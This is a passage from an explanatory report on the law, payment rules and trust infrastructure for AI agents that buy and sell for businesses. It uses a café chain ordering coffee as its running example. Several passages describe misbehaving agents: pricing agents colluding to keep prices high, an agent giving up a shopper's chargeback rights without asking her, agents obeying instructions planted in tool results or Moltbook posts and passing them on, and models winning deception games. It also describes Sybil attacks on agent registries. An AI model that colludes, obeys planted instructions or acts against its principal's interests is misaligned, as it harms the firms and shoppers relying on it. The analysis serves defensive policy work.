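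Unlike the US Act, the Model Law also has a rule for unexpected actions. A firm may not rely on an action by the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the firm knew, or should have known, this. The rule protects the user of a malfunctioning agent, but only against a counterparty that had reason to notice the problem.

### Paying for the 40 sacks

Suppose the signed messages show that the chain's own agent ordered 40 sacks. Under US law, the chain has by default bought them. One of two exceptions in Section 10 of the Act applies if the firms had agreed on a procedure to detect errors, and the chain followed it but the roaster didn't. The chain can then avoid the effect of an error that the roaster would have caught by following the procedure. An agreement to restate quantities in kilograms could be such a procedure, so a confirmation step also has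 legal value.

The other way out is open only to an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a company's electronic agent. She can avoid the result if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. She must also notify the company promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. If the café manager had typed 40 instead of 14 into the roaster's ordering window, and the window had no confirmation step, she could probably have cancelled on this ground. On a plain reading, the rule does not cover a mistake by her agent, so a shopper who sends a personal agent to a store may also give up this protection without knowing it.

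Under the ordinary law of mistake, a US court may still release a buyer from a contract made by serious mistake if the seller had reason to know about the mistake and the buyer had not taken on the risk. An order for 40 sacks from a customer that has bought between 12 and 16 every fortnight for a year is suspicious. But if only the roaster's agent saw the order, it isn't obvious whose knowledge counts.

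In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal considered whether an exchange could reverse trades made by computers on both sides. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the supply of market prices. A trading program run by B2C2 then sold ether at about 250 times the market rate to customers whose positions the exchange was closing automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not been aware of anyone's mistake, and upheld the trades. It held that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them, because its terms described completed trades as irreversible. Lord Mance dissented, arguing that the court should ask what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of such prices.

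The majority's test suits a program that always does what its author wrote. It fits the roaster's selling agent poorly, because no programmer decided how the agent should react to 40 sacks, and its answer may differ between two runs. Lord Mance's approach and the Model Law's are easier to apply, since both depend on what the firm should have realised. Under the Model Law, however, the roaster could argue that the chain should have expected this kind of error, because everyone who uses a language model knows that it sometimes gets numbers wrong. A court would then have to decide whether a firm that knew mistakes were likely can still be surprised by a particular one.

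If the buying agent ordered 14 sacks and the roaster's agent entered 40, the chain is in a much stronger position. It never agreed to buy the other 26, and US sales law generally lets a buyer keep what it ordered and reject the excess. But if the roaster's agent wrote back "40 sacks, arriving Thursday" and the buying agent replied "Great, thank you", as a model in the habit of agreeing politely might, the roaster can argue that the chain accepted the new quantity.

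The case of the bags and crates has the oldest precedent. In *Raffles v Wichelhaus* (1864), an English court heard a dispute over cotton due to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name had sailed, one in October and one in December, and the buyer and seller had each meant a different one. Lawyers usually take the judgment to mean that there was no contract. US courts today ask whether one side had reason to know what the other meant, and earlier orders count as evidence. If the café chain had always bought coffee in bags, a court would probably accept its reading. If this was the firms' first deal and neither reading was more reasonable, there is no contract, and each firm largely bears what it has already spent.

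Whichever firm loses money may try to recover it from the company that supplied its agent. Software contracts commonly limit such claims, often to what the customer paid in fees, so a small monthly subscription may offer little cover for a $12,400 order. Blaming the software does not work. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had given a customer wrong information about a bereavement fare, and the airline argued, in the tribunal's summary, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The customer in that case dealt with the chatbot in person, but a tribunal would have little reason to be more lenient if the customer had sent an agent.

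## Who could set rules that bind both sides?

The argument over the 40 sacks would have been much shorter if the café chain and the roaster had agreed beforehand on what counts as an order and whose records decide a dispute. Organisations that connect their computer systems have signed such agreements for decades.

### Agreeing before connecting

In 2002, NIST published SP 800-47, a guide for organisations that wanted to link their IT systems. *Managing the Security of Information Exchanges* (Dempsey, Pillitteri and Regenscheid, 2021) revised it to cover exchanges of information more generally. In NIST's announcement, Brewer (2021) explained the principle that information needs the same or similar protection when it moves from one organisation to another. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Releases Data Exchange Security Guide* lists four phases: planning, establishing, maintaining and eventually discontinuing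 the exchange. NIST also supplies sample agreements.

The 2002 edition, NIST's *Security Guide for Interconnecting Information Technology Systems*, put the technical and security requirements in an interconnection security agreement and each organisation's responsibilities in a memorandum. Either organisation could cut the connection immediately in an emergency. NIST's catalogue of security controls also calls for agreements. Under the relevant control, which CSF Tools' *CA-3* reproduces, the parties document the interface, the security and privacy requirements, the controls, each side's responsibilities and the impact level of the information (how much harm a breach would do), and they review the agreement at set intervals.

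This works well when a connection keeps behaving as described, as a link that sends stock figures does. But the roaster's agent may bargain quite differently after a change of model or prompt, even though its interface is the same.

### What two agent operators would add

The first addition is a shared vocabulary. Reid and colleagues want agreements to define terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". The chain and the roaster could specify that quantities are given in sacks of a stated weight, that dates start with the year, and that "authorised" means someone with the power to commit the firm has approved the price.

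The agreement would also define what each agent may commit its principal to. It could make any order above $10,000, or any promise of exclusivity, void until a named employee confirms it. A ceiling this high reveals little about the most the chain would pay for 14 sacks. Reid and colleagues also recommend standards of conduct, which each firm can use to configure its agent and an arbitrator can apply in a dispute. For example, the firms could ban false statements about stock.

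Agreeing on how to report incidents is harder, because a firm that admits a problem may be admitting liability. Suppose the chain discovers that somebody has planted instructions in its buying agent. The agreement could require the chain to warn the roaster within an hour, and make the roaster bear the risk of any order it accepts after the warning. The chain would then save money by giving notice quickly, and the roaster would have a reason to act on it. The firms also need a rule for orders in progress when one of them uses its right to disconnect.

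Finally, both firms would test their agents together before connecting them, and again whenever either firm changes its agent's model, tools or instructions in a way that could affect the other. The roaster would have to say that something important had changed, but needn't disclose the new prompt.

A contract can contain all this, but somebody has to negotiate it. If 50 café chains each bought from the same 20 roasters, they would need 1,000 separate agreements, or 70 if they all joined one marketplace. A contract also doesn't protect people who haven't signed it.

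| Who sets the rules | What it can require | What it can observe | How it punishes a breach | Whom or what it leaves out | Conflicting interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two firms, by contract | Anything lawful that both accept | Its own records and whatever the other firm must hand over | Damages, cancellation | Everyone who hasn't signed | Each wants terms that favour itself, and the larger firm often gets them |
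| A marketplace | Message formats, logs, tests and conduct, as conditions of entry | Both sides' activity on the marketplace | Suspension, withheld payments | Deals made elsewhere, firms it rejects | It earns fees on sales and may sell goods itself |
| A payment network | Registered agents, approved credentials | The payment and any purchase data sent with it | Refused payments, reversed charges, loss of registration | Other ways of paying, and most of the bargaining | It earns fees on payments and sells services to the firms it approves |
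| A standards body | Nothing, unless someone else adopts its standard | Very little | At most, it withholds certification | Firms that ignore the standard | Many of its contributors work for competing vendors |
| A regulator | Whatever its legal powers allow | Records it can compel firms to produce | Fines, orders | Firms and conduct outside its jurisdiction | It may come under political or industry pressure |

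### When the marketplace writes the rules

A marketplace operator has the strongest position of any private rule-setter. It can reject a message with no unit in the quantity field, keep one log of both sides' messages, and suspend an agent within seconds. It can also show buyers how a seller has behaved. Reid and colleagues point out that a reputation system depends on persistent identity, because otherwise an agent with a bad record can return under a new name.

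In one example, a marketplace bans collusion and requires sellers to monitor their agents' written reasoning. If a seller finds its agent reasoning about keeping prices high, the seller must tell the marketplace's operator and withdraw the agent. If no seller reports anything, the operator can still notice the matching price rises and suspend the agents involved.

But the operator may have little reason to look for collusion. In the earlier example of two roasters in one town, collusion raised the price from $300 to $330 a sack and cut weekly sales from 200 sacks to 180. A marketplace with a 5% commission would earn $3,000 a week at the lower price and $2,970 at the higher one. It would gain $30 a week by stopping the collusion, and would have to suspend its two main sellers to do so.

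Reid and colleagues deliberately leave market failures out of their analysis and treat a platform that runs its own agents as another participant. This simplifies the framework but omits a serious problem. A participant that also writes the rules can see its rivals' bids, rank its own goods first and decide whose agents may enter. Amazon, which sells goods itself, has blocked Meta's Muse from its store. Whether or not that decision was justified, the makers of shopping agents can't regard Amazon as a neutral rule-maker.

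### How a card network admits an agent

Card networks already bind buyers and sellers who have never met. A shopper has a contract with the bank that issued the card, and a shop has one with an acquirer (the bank or processor that handles its card payments). Visa writes rules for the financial institutions and refers merchants to their agreements with their acquirers. Its rules reach both the shopper and the shop through these contracts.

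Agents disrupt the checks that these rules rely on. In 3-D Secure, a common system for authenticating online card payments, the card issuer can assess up to 150 pieces of data, such as the device, its location and how the shopper types. FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, a law firm's analysis, explains that an agent running in a data centre has no typing rhythm, so the issuer asks for a one-time code. The agent can't receive the code, and the payment fails.

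Visa has built a separate route, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in which the company behind the agent first supplies its legal name, website, location, contact details and a business identifier, such as a tax number. Visa's systems then record the company as an "AI_AGENT" that may request payment tokens. The company also registers with the Visa Agent Registry Service, so that Visa can verify the agent's signature whenever the agent requests payment credentials. The company needs Visa's approval to move from a sandbox to certification, and again before it can handle real payments.

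A small developer can instead go through an "agent enabler", a company that connects to Visa on behalf of many developers. This saves the developer a lot of work, but Visa then depends on the enabler for much of its information about the developer.

Next, the shopper adds a card. The agent doesn't store the card number and instead uses a token from Visa. The issuer may ask the shopper to confirm her identity, for example with a text message. Her phone or computer then creates a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to that device. The agent needs a passkey to create a purchase instruction for her, unless Visa has approved an exception.

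When the agent visits a shop, it signs its request. The shop's system reconstructs the signed text from the request and verifies the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom* reports that the shop, or the company that delivers its web pages, checks signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

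Mastercard's programme, Agent Pay, is similar. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard registers and verifies an agent before giving it payment tokens. A shop can recognise the agent through Web Bot Auth, an emerging standard for signing automated web requests. The content delivery network that serves the shop's pages can do this check, so the shop doesn't need new code. The agent then enters a token that fits the card fields of the ordinary checkout form. Shops that want closer integration can also receive data about what the shopper intended, including the basket, the spending limit and how long the permission lasts.

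PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes the line "Only registered agents can transact" from a product document. That can be true only of payments made with the agents' tokens. An unregistered agent that has a shopper's real card number can type it into a checkout page, as the shopper would. Most agent-placed orders on Forter's network in late November came through ordinary web pages, though some of those agents may have been registered.

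Registration also doesn't assure a shop that an agent will buy the right thing. Visa's onboarding form collects details that identify the company and set up the technical connection, but it has no fields on how well the agent follows a shopper's wishes or resists planted instructions.

### Who pays for the wrong filter?

Suppose the café manager asks her personal agent to spend about $40 on a replacement water filter for her kitchen, and it buys the wrong model for $80. The filter works, the shop delivered what the agent ordered, and nobody stole anything.

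In *Agentic commerce liability is still being written*, Suresh separates fraud from this kind of mistake. Suresh works for Worldpay, a payment processor that sells fraud protection to merchants and argues for their interests. If an agent has authenticated properly and uses a valid token, existing rules for such payments generally apply. The issuer carries the risk of fraud, and cardholders keep their right to a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a disputed payment. But the networks haven't settled who pays when an agent misunderstands its instructions.

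FBT Gibbons (which used generative AI tools to prepare its analysis) found that Visa's core rules had provisions for agent transactions by April 2026. These require the Visa-issued token and identity checks that follow the Visa Intelligent Commerce specifications. *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) dates Visa's release of a new framework to 18 April. FBT Gibbons found that Mastercard's public processing rules did not mention agents, so banks had to work out from older rules how to treat agent transactions.

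Those older rules divide payments into two classes. In the first, the cardholder takes part at the moment of payment. In the second, the merchant charges a stored card with permission the cardholder gave it earlier. If an agent waits two weeks for a price to fall and then buys from a shop its user has never visited, the payment fits neither class, because the user isn't there and never gave that shop permission to charge her.

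Consumer law may not help the manager either. For debit cards, US Regulation E protects her from transfers by someone who lacked the authority to make them. She gave her agent access, so FBT Gibbons thinks the law may treat its purchase as authorised, even though it wasn't what she wanted. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that credit cards give shoppers different grounds for a dispute. One covers goods that a merchant failed to deliver as agreed, but here the shop delivered what the agent ordered.

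| What went wrong | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief misuses a properly issued agent token | Generally the issuer |
| The shop sends something other than what the agent ordered | The shop, through an ordinary chargeback |
| The agent buys the wrong filter by card | Unsettled between the shopper, the shop, the bank and the agent's maker |
| The agent buys the wrong filter through x402 | The shopper, unless the shop agrees to a refund |

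American Express has promised to protect its card members when registered agents make purchases for them. Suresh observes that the promise doesn't settle what the merchant loses if a card member complains about the agent's behaviour. A merchant with no signed record of what the shopper authorised is in a weak position, because issuers tend to side with cardholders. Some shoppers will also falsely blame an agent for a purchase they regret.

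Mastercard's answer is Verifiable Intent, an open framework it announced in March. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions* describes a tamper-resistant record that links the shopper's identity, her instructions and the result. As with any mandate, the record's value depends on how specific the instructions are. If she had asked for "a filter for my machine" without adding "about $40", the record would not show that $80 was too much.

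An enforcement attorney from New York argued at a banking conference in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. That would put the cost on the company best able to fix the agent. The provider would need evidence to distinguish the agent's mistakes from purchases the shopper simply regrets, and it might respond by asking shoppers to confirm every purchase.

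The last row of the table concerns x402, a protocol from Coinbase that lets agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens that usually track the dollar. Payments settle instantly, and the payer has no right to have them reversed. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but they usually do so only when a court or government agency asks. If a shop offered a 3% discount for paying this way, an agent told to find the lowest price would accept. It would save the manager $2.40 on the $80 filter but give up her chargeback rights without asking her.

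The card programmes also don't cover most of what happens between firms. The chain might pay for its coffee order through a monthly invoice instead of a card, and even a network that handles the payment receives no information about the bargaining that led to it. Both gaps may narrow. In June, Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines for agents that pay each other continuously, often in tiny amounts, with more than 30 companies among its first supporters.

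### Testing together

A payment network can organise tests that no shop or agent maker could arrange alone. Visa's Agentic Ready programme lets participants test agent payments with live cards and real merchants under controlled conditions. They check card enrolment, authentication and authorisation, and look for weaknesses before agents buy on a large scale. These tests concentrate on payment, so they probably wouldn't reveal that two firms count an order in different units, such as bags and crates.

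Reid and colleagues propose a shared sandbox for whole interactions, with results available to every participant. They also want joint attack exercises, in which testers would compromise one agent and watch whether its messages cause other agents to pass on the malicious instructions. Lee and Tiwari named this effect "prompt infection" in 2024. Tests of individual agents can't reliably predict how far such instructions will spread.

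The number of joint tests grows quickly as agents are added. Ten buying agents and ten selling agents make 100 pairs. Agents don't behave identically every time, so testers might run each pair 30 times, for 3,000 negotiations in all. Each time one firm changed its agent, they would have to repeat 300 of them. Testing in pairs would also miss failures that occur only when many agents interact.

Firms may also worry that rivals will study their agents' bargaining habits. A neutral operator could run the tests with invented budgets and report only the failures. A firm whose agent negotiates unusually well might still prefer not to take part, which is one reason to make testing a condition of entry.

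The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has planned work in this area under the name Scaling Trust. Reid and colleagues cite the programme's thesis as an example of efforts to build test environments where agents compete and cooperate. The thesis describes intentions, and they cite no results from it. They still list methods for testing many organisations' agents together as an open problem.

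### Watching the whole market

Some harms are visible only to someone who can observe many firms at once. Suppose two roasters' prices rise from $300 to $330 over six weeks, in steps of $5, and each roaster follows the other within an hour. Each roaster's own records show a series of sensible responses to a competitor. A marketplace operator can see the pattern in both sets of prices and check whether green coffee became more expensive over the same period. If it did, the roasters may have just passed on their costs.

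The monitor should look at buyers too. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility of purchasing agents for different companies agreeing on a maximum price to pay suppliers. The cafés' agents might do this when buying from the roasters.

Agents can cause trouble without an agreement, by reacting in the same way. If one roaster cuts its price by $2 and 200 cafés' agents notice within a minute, they might order 2,800 sacks from a firm that has 500. The roaster raises its price, the agents all move to the next-cheapest supplier, and the same thing happens there. Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and the resulting trade, and circuit breakers that pause the market when too many agents move together. A single café could delay its own agent, but it would lose most bargains to cafés with faster agents.

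The same difficulty arises with anything the agents share, such as a marketplace's limited delivery slots. Reid and colleagues cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models drew on fisheries, pastures and other renewable resources. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, although they could have sustained it. A firm that tells its agent to hold back leaves more for agents that don't. Research on human communities has found that shared resources can survive when somebody monitors their use, enforces quotas and increases penalties for repeated breaches. An agent market would need someone with the power to do this.

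Monitoring carries its own risk, because a monitor looking for collusion collects competitors' prices, costs and perhaps planned orders, the same information a cartel would want. The monitor must not pass one roaster's data to another or sell it back to them as market advice. In a 2025 trial by Swift, the bank messaging network, 13 banks improved their fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer data. A similar, less intrusive approach might work for coffee prices, but an investigator would eventually need the actual figures to prove collusion.

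### What standards bodies and regulators have done

A voluntary standard can become binding when an organisation with power over payments or contracts adopts it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, published RFC 9421 in 2024 as a general way to sign web requests. The task force cannot punish anyone who ignores the standard. But Visa's protocol uses RFC 9421, and so does Web Bot Auth, which Mastercard adopted. An agent that fails to sign its requests correctly may now be unable to use Visa's or Mastercard's programmes.

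The Linux Foundation hosts A2A and, since December 2025, the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data. Both are usable standards for communication, but they don't specify what "18" means in a coffee order or who pays for a mistake.

NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative covers more of the problem but was still at an early stage in the spring. According to Pillsbury, it is meant to support industry-led standards for security, identity, testing and interaction between agents from different vendors. It began with a request for information on agent security, with comments due in March, and listening sessions in April with the financial, health and education sectors. In November, NIST was still planning its related identity demonstration. NIST's frameworks don't bind private firms, though they often influence what regulators expect and what large customers demand.

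EMVCo, which maintains the technical specifications behind card payments, has set up a task force on agents. Suresh hopes its work will eventually support a fairer division of losses, but the card networks decide how to divide them.

Regulators could bind firms that would never adopt rules voluntarily. In August 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau began reconsidering who may access a consumer's financial data as her representative, and whether that representative should have a duty to act in her interest. Its decision will affect which companies can offer agents that use bank data. FBT Gibbons points out that it won't settle who pays when the wrong filter causes a loss.

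Older regulations can also be an obstacle. European payment rules require strong customer authentication, and Suresh says that, as written, they can prevent an agent from completing a purchase. The rules protect people from thieves who have their card details, so exempting agents altogether would be a mistake. Regulators would need to specify when a shopper's earlier approval is enough.

### Common infrastructure and its gatekeepers

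In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and colleagues argue that training each agent to behave well doesn't fully determine how agents from different makers will interact. They say society also needs shared systems outside the agents that can attribute actions to an agent and its user, shape how agents deal with each other, and detect and remedy harm. Reid and colleagues draw on this work when they propose commitment devices, which would let an agent make a promise that its counterparty can enforce.

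Chan and colleagues compare such infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that secures connections to websites. The comparison is encouraging because HTTPS works between strangers and no single company owns it. But browser makers decide which certificate authorities to trust. In 2018, Google's Chrome stopped accepting certificates from the old system of Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, after the company had issued some improperly. No court or regulator had to act. A company with that much power can use it to protect the public or to shut out a competitor.

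Agent infrastructure is not yet that unified. Reid and colleagues warn that firms may struggle to use shared systems if Microsoft, AWS and Google adopt different standards, or implement the same one differently. They see no obvious institution to connect the vendors' identity systems. Visa (2026) offers businesses a partial solution with Intelligent Commerce Connect, a single integration that works with several agent protocols and payment networks. A small roaster using it wouldn't have to build a connection for each protocol, but would depend on Visa for access to customers' agents, including those that don't pay with Visa.

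The networks have commercial reasons to want this position. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that they are competing for business payments and for control of the rules for authenticating and authorising agents in those payments. In June, Visa (2026) announced an agent-scoring service and an agentic registry. Mastercard sells merchants Agent Connect, a service that presents their products to participating agents. A network could therefore approve an agent, score it, connect it to shops and collect a fee when it buys something. This doesn't prove that either network treats anyone unfairly, and both lose money if fraud drives shoppers away. But an agent maker with a poor score would want to know whether the score was due to a failed security test or to its use of a rival's service.

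Some of the fragmentation may soon disappear. Adams (2026), in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*, reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments company Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. If the protocol lets an agent maker prove its identity once for both networks, small developers will save time and shops will have fewer systems to support. If the networks also share their decisions about whom to reject, one mistaken rejection could exclude an agent from most card payments. The networks could instead share the identity check but make those decisions separately, give reasons for each rejection, and let someone outside the networks hear appeals.

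## What protection is left when the counterparty is unknown and no rules are shared?

Contracts, marketplaces and card networks can bind the café chain and its regular roaster. They help much less when the buying agent has to find a new supplier on the web. Suppose an agent for Harbour Coffee, a firm the chain does not know, offers 14 sacks at $290 each, or $4,060, payable in advance.

Nobody can make the seller's agent carry an identity. Reid and colleagues point out that a commercial platform can issue credentials to the agents it hosts but has no incentive to issue them to anyone else's. An agent that someone runs on a home computer has no comparable issuer. If Harbour Coffee takes the $4,060 and sends nothing, it can return next week under a new name, such as Hilltop Coffee.

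Relying on the buying agent to judge the seller's character offers poor protection. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden adversary. Models in the deceiving role won 70% of the games, although the two sides win about equally often when competent people play.

### Six grounds for trusting a stranger

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) compares six grounds on which one agent might trust another. It calls an agent's self-description "claim" and a third party's endorsement "brief".

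| Ground | What it rests on | What Harbour Coffee might offer | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-description | The agent's own account of its identity and skills | An agent card that reads "wholesale coffee since 2009" | Anyone can write one |
| Third-party claim | A credential signed by an issuer the buyer trusts | A trade body's certificate | The issuer may be careless, or the certificate out of date |
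| Proof | Cryptographic evidence of an action or of the software in use | A signed offer | It doesn't show good intentions, or that any coffee exists |
| Stake | Money the seller forfeits for breaking the rules | A $1,000 deposit held by someone else | Cheating may pay more than the deposit, or nobody can establish fault |
| Reputation | Ratings from earlier customers | 4.7 out of 5 from 100 reviewers | Ratings can be fake, and a good record can precede a large fraud |
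| Constraint | Limits on what the other side can cause to happen | Nothing, since the chain sets the limits itself | Tight limits block useful deals, and lies still pass through permitted messages |

The $1,000 deposit won't deter a seller who can steal $4,060. If the chain has only an even chance of proving fault, the deposit would have to exceed $8,120 to make cheating unprofitable. An honest small roaster may not be able to tie up that much for each new customer, and Hu and Rong acknowledge that high stakes favour rich participants. The two firms would also need someone to hold the money and decide who was at fault.

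Another weakness of credentials and ratings is that they describe an agent's past, so they can't show whether a planted instruction has hijacked the agent mid-conversation.

Hu and Rong conclude that no single ground for trust is enough and propose four tiers of checks that become stricter as the possible harm grows. In the first tier, an agent could read public information relying on self-descriptions and whatever credentials exist. The second, for small, reversible payments, would require signed authority, receipts and perhaps a refundable deposit. The third, for high-stakes actions, would require proofs, a stake that matches the worst possible loss, and human review of exceptions. The fourth, for life-critical uses, would add human approval and backup systems. The chain might put a trial order for one sack in the second tier and a season's supply in the third.

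This is a sensible way to organise a policy, but Hu and Rong didn't test it, and existing protocols supply only parts of it. A2A relies mainly on self-description and each company's own limits, while AP2 relies mainly on signed mandates. Of the three protocols the paper compares, only ERC-8004, a blockchain standard, includes stakes, and that part was not yet in use by May 2026.

### Ninety fake customers

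Suppose ten real customers have given Harbour Coffee an average rating of 2 out of 5. Its owner then registers 90 agents, and each gives it a 5. The average of all 100 ratings is now (20 + 450) / 100 = 4.7. Posing as many parties in this way is called a Sybil attack.

If the rating service traces all 90 agents to one principal and counts them as a single rating of 5, the average is 25 ÷ 11, or about 2.3. Without this tracing, using the median instead of the average would not have helped, because most of the ratings are fake and the median would be 5.

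Tracing requires somebody to connect each agent to a principal. Reid and colleagues suggest giving each person at most one root credential and binding all their agents to it. Online services approximate this with state documents, phone numbers or credit cards, which are hard to extend to everyone.

Linking agents to people reduces privacy, because whoever keeps the link could also learn which firms deal with each other. A café that depends on one roaster may not dare give it a bad rating if the roaster can find out who wrote it. A zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could reduce this exposure by letting a reviewer show that it holds a valid credential without showing whose. But an issuer still has to check the person first, which excludes people without the right documents or a bank card.

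Counting by principal also overcounts some reviews and undercounts others. If Harbour's owner pays 90 real people to write reviews, each has a separate credential and the attack succeeds. If 30 cafés in one chain order separately and have different experiences, they still share one vote.

Once buyers can see the 2.3 rating, the owner's easiest response is to abandon the name and start again under a new one. This works if buyers prefer a seller with no ratings to one with bad ratings. Entry fees or strict limits on newcomers discourage it, but they also burden honest newcomers.

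### Registries that anyone can join

ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026. It provides one registry for agents' identities, one for ratings, and one for independent checks of their work. Anyone can register an agent, and nobody can remove a competitor's. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May. The registry for independent checks was not yet running on any of them.

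| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as probable Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

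Most of the 173,473 registrations were therefore placeholders. At least 98.7% of the ratings on each blockchain came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. At the median cost on Base, Harbour's 90 fake ratings would cost about 24 cents.

Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This method could flag innocent people, for example if a platform pays the first fees of all its new users. But the largest groups worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which looks much more like automation than independent opinion.

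A single rating can also badly distort an agent's average, because the registry accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average to zero.

The standard does warn that a plain average is open to Sybil attacks. It leaves filtering to outside services, but those that would judge the reviewers do not yet exist. There has been little to steal so far. Among the agents on Base whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace, the median had received 70 cents. They did not establish whether manipulated scores had caused anyone a loss.

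They recommend limiting the range of each score, capping the influence of each principal rather than each account, and tying ratings to real payments. The cap on each principal's influence matters most, because without it Harbour's owner could meet a payment requirement by buying from himself 90 times and paying only the transaction fees.

Project NANDA, which began at MIT, is building a registry run by many institutions instead of one. Reid and colleagues describe plans for it to show each agent's accuracy, timeliness and number of incidents. These signals come from agents' reports about each other, so agents could collude to distort them, and no operator is responsible for the resulting score. Reid and colleagues give no figures for NANDA's use, but they describe agents in the AI Village experiment that have listed themselves on two public registries and built their own contact page for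 outside agents.

*AGTP-TRUST* (2026), an early proposal for an internet standard, would give each agent a trust score between 0 and 1 and show separately whether anyone has verified its identity cryptographically. This would stop buyers from mistaking a good record for a proven identity. But a "governance authority" issues the score, so strangers would first have to agree on an authority.

Reid and colleagues knew of no working reputation system that both resists Sybil attacks and corrects for language models' tendency to give praise more weight than criticism when they summarise opinions.

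A stranger can also reach the buying agent through a tool. For example, a price-comparison service that the agent finds in a public directory might return correct prices along with a hidden instruction to forward the chain's order history. If other companies' agents use the same service, the instruction can reach dozens of firms that have no dealings with each other. Reid and colleagues cite research on one common type of tool server, where signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Publishers can sign their tools, but as with agent cards, a signature shows only who published them.

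### What happened on Moltbook

Most of the field evidence on agents that read messages from strangers comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Its members post, comment and vote. Many run on OpenClaw, which, according to Fortune (2026), runs on the owner's computer and can access files and messaging apps. An agent that obeys a malicious post may therefore expose its owner's files and messages.

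The security company Wiz found a key in Moltbook's public code that let anyone read and change the entire database. Wiz reports in *Hacking Moltbook* that the platform's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each. Anyone could register agents without limit, and people could post as agents because the platform did not check whether an account belonged to an AI. An intruder could also take over any account or rewrite posts that thousands of agents would read, so agents could not rely on karma to decide whom to trust. Wiz alerted Moltbook's maintainer on the evening of 31 January, who fixed the last vulnerability a little over three hours later.

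Wiz could count the owners only because Moltbook kept a table linking them to their agents. The same flaw exposed that table, including owners' email addresses, which shows that keeping records to trace agents can put their owners' privacy at risk.

Even fewer agents are active. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) found about 185,000 active agents behind more than 4 million posts.

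An assessment of the first 72 hours flagged 506 prompt injection attacks, or about seven an hour, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*. The figure doesn't show how many agents obeyed. Later estimates of how common such attacks were depend heavily on the sample. Keane (2026), in *Measuring AI-to-AI Prompt Injection in the Wild*, reports a rate of 18.85% in a first collection and 10.07% in a larger one, and attributes the difference to one very active agent. However, the 4,209 injections in the first collection are only 8.8% of its 47,735 items, so the two rates may not have been calculated in the same way. *When Agents Talk* (2026) used a wider category and found that 18.28% of 228,684 posts over 17 days were toxic, manipulative or malicious. Some of these posts tried to collect passwords or keys.

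People were behind much of this. Researchers quoted by The Decoder found that an owner could order an agent to publish an exact text, and that supposed agent activity was consistent with people running automated accounts. Moltbook is therefore better evidence of how people use a network that lets them create agents for free than of what agents do when left alone, for which it is weak evidence. The café chain has to withstand a malicious message whether a person or a model wrote it.

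Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook, whose founders joined Meta's AI research unit. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook*, a Meta vice-president described the purchase internally as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners". That description was generous, because six weeks earlier the site had been unable to tell agents from people. The Decoder reported that existing customers could keep using it temporarily.

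In October, Meta's chief executive said he wanted billions of Muse agents to work together in a network, as Yildirim (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg Wants To Build A Giant Online Network Of AI Agents*. Meta could limit Sybil attacks on this network by tying each Muse to a verified person. But the network would then no longer be an open environment, because every participant would have accepted Meta's rules.

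### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how agents treat people with no authority over them. They set up six OpenClaw agents on separate virtual machines, with email, long-term memory, a chat server and almost unrestricted control of their own machines. Four ran on the open model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

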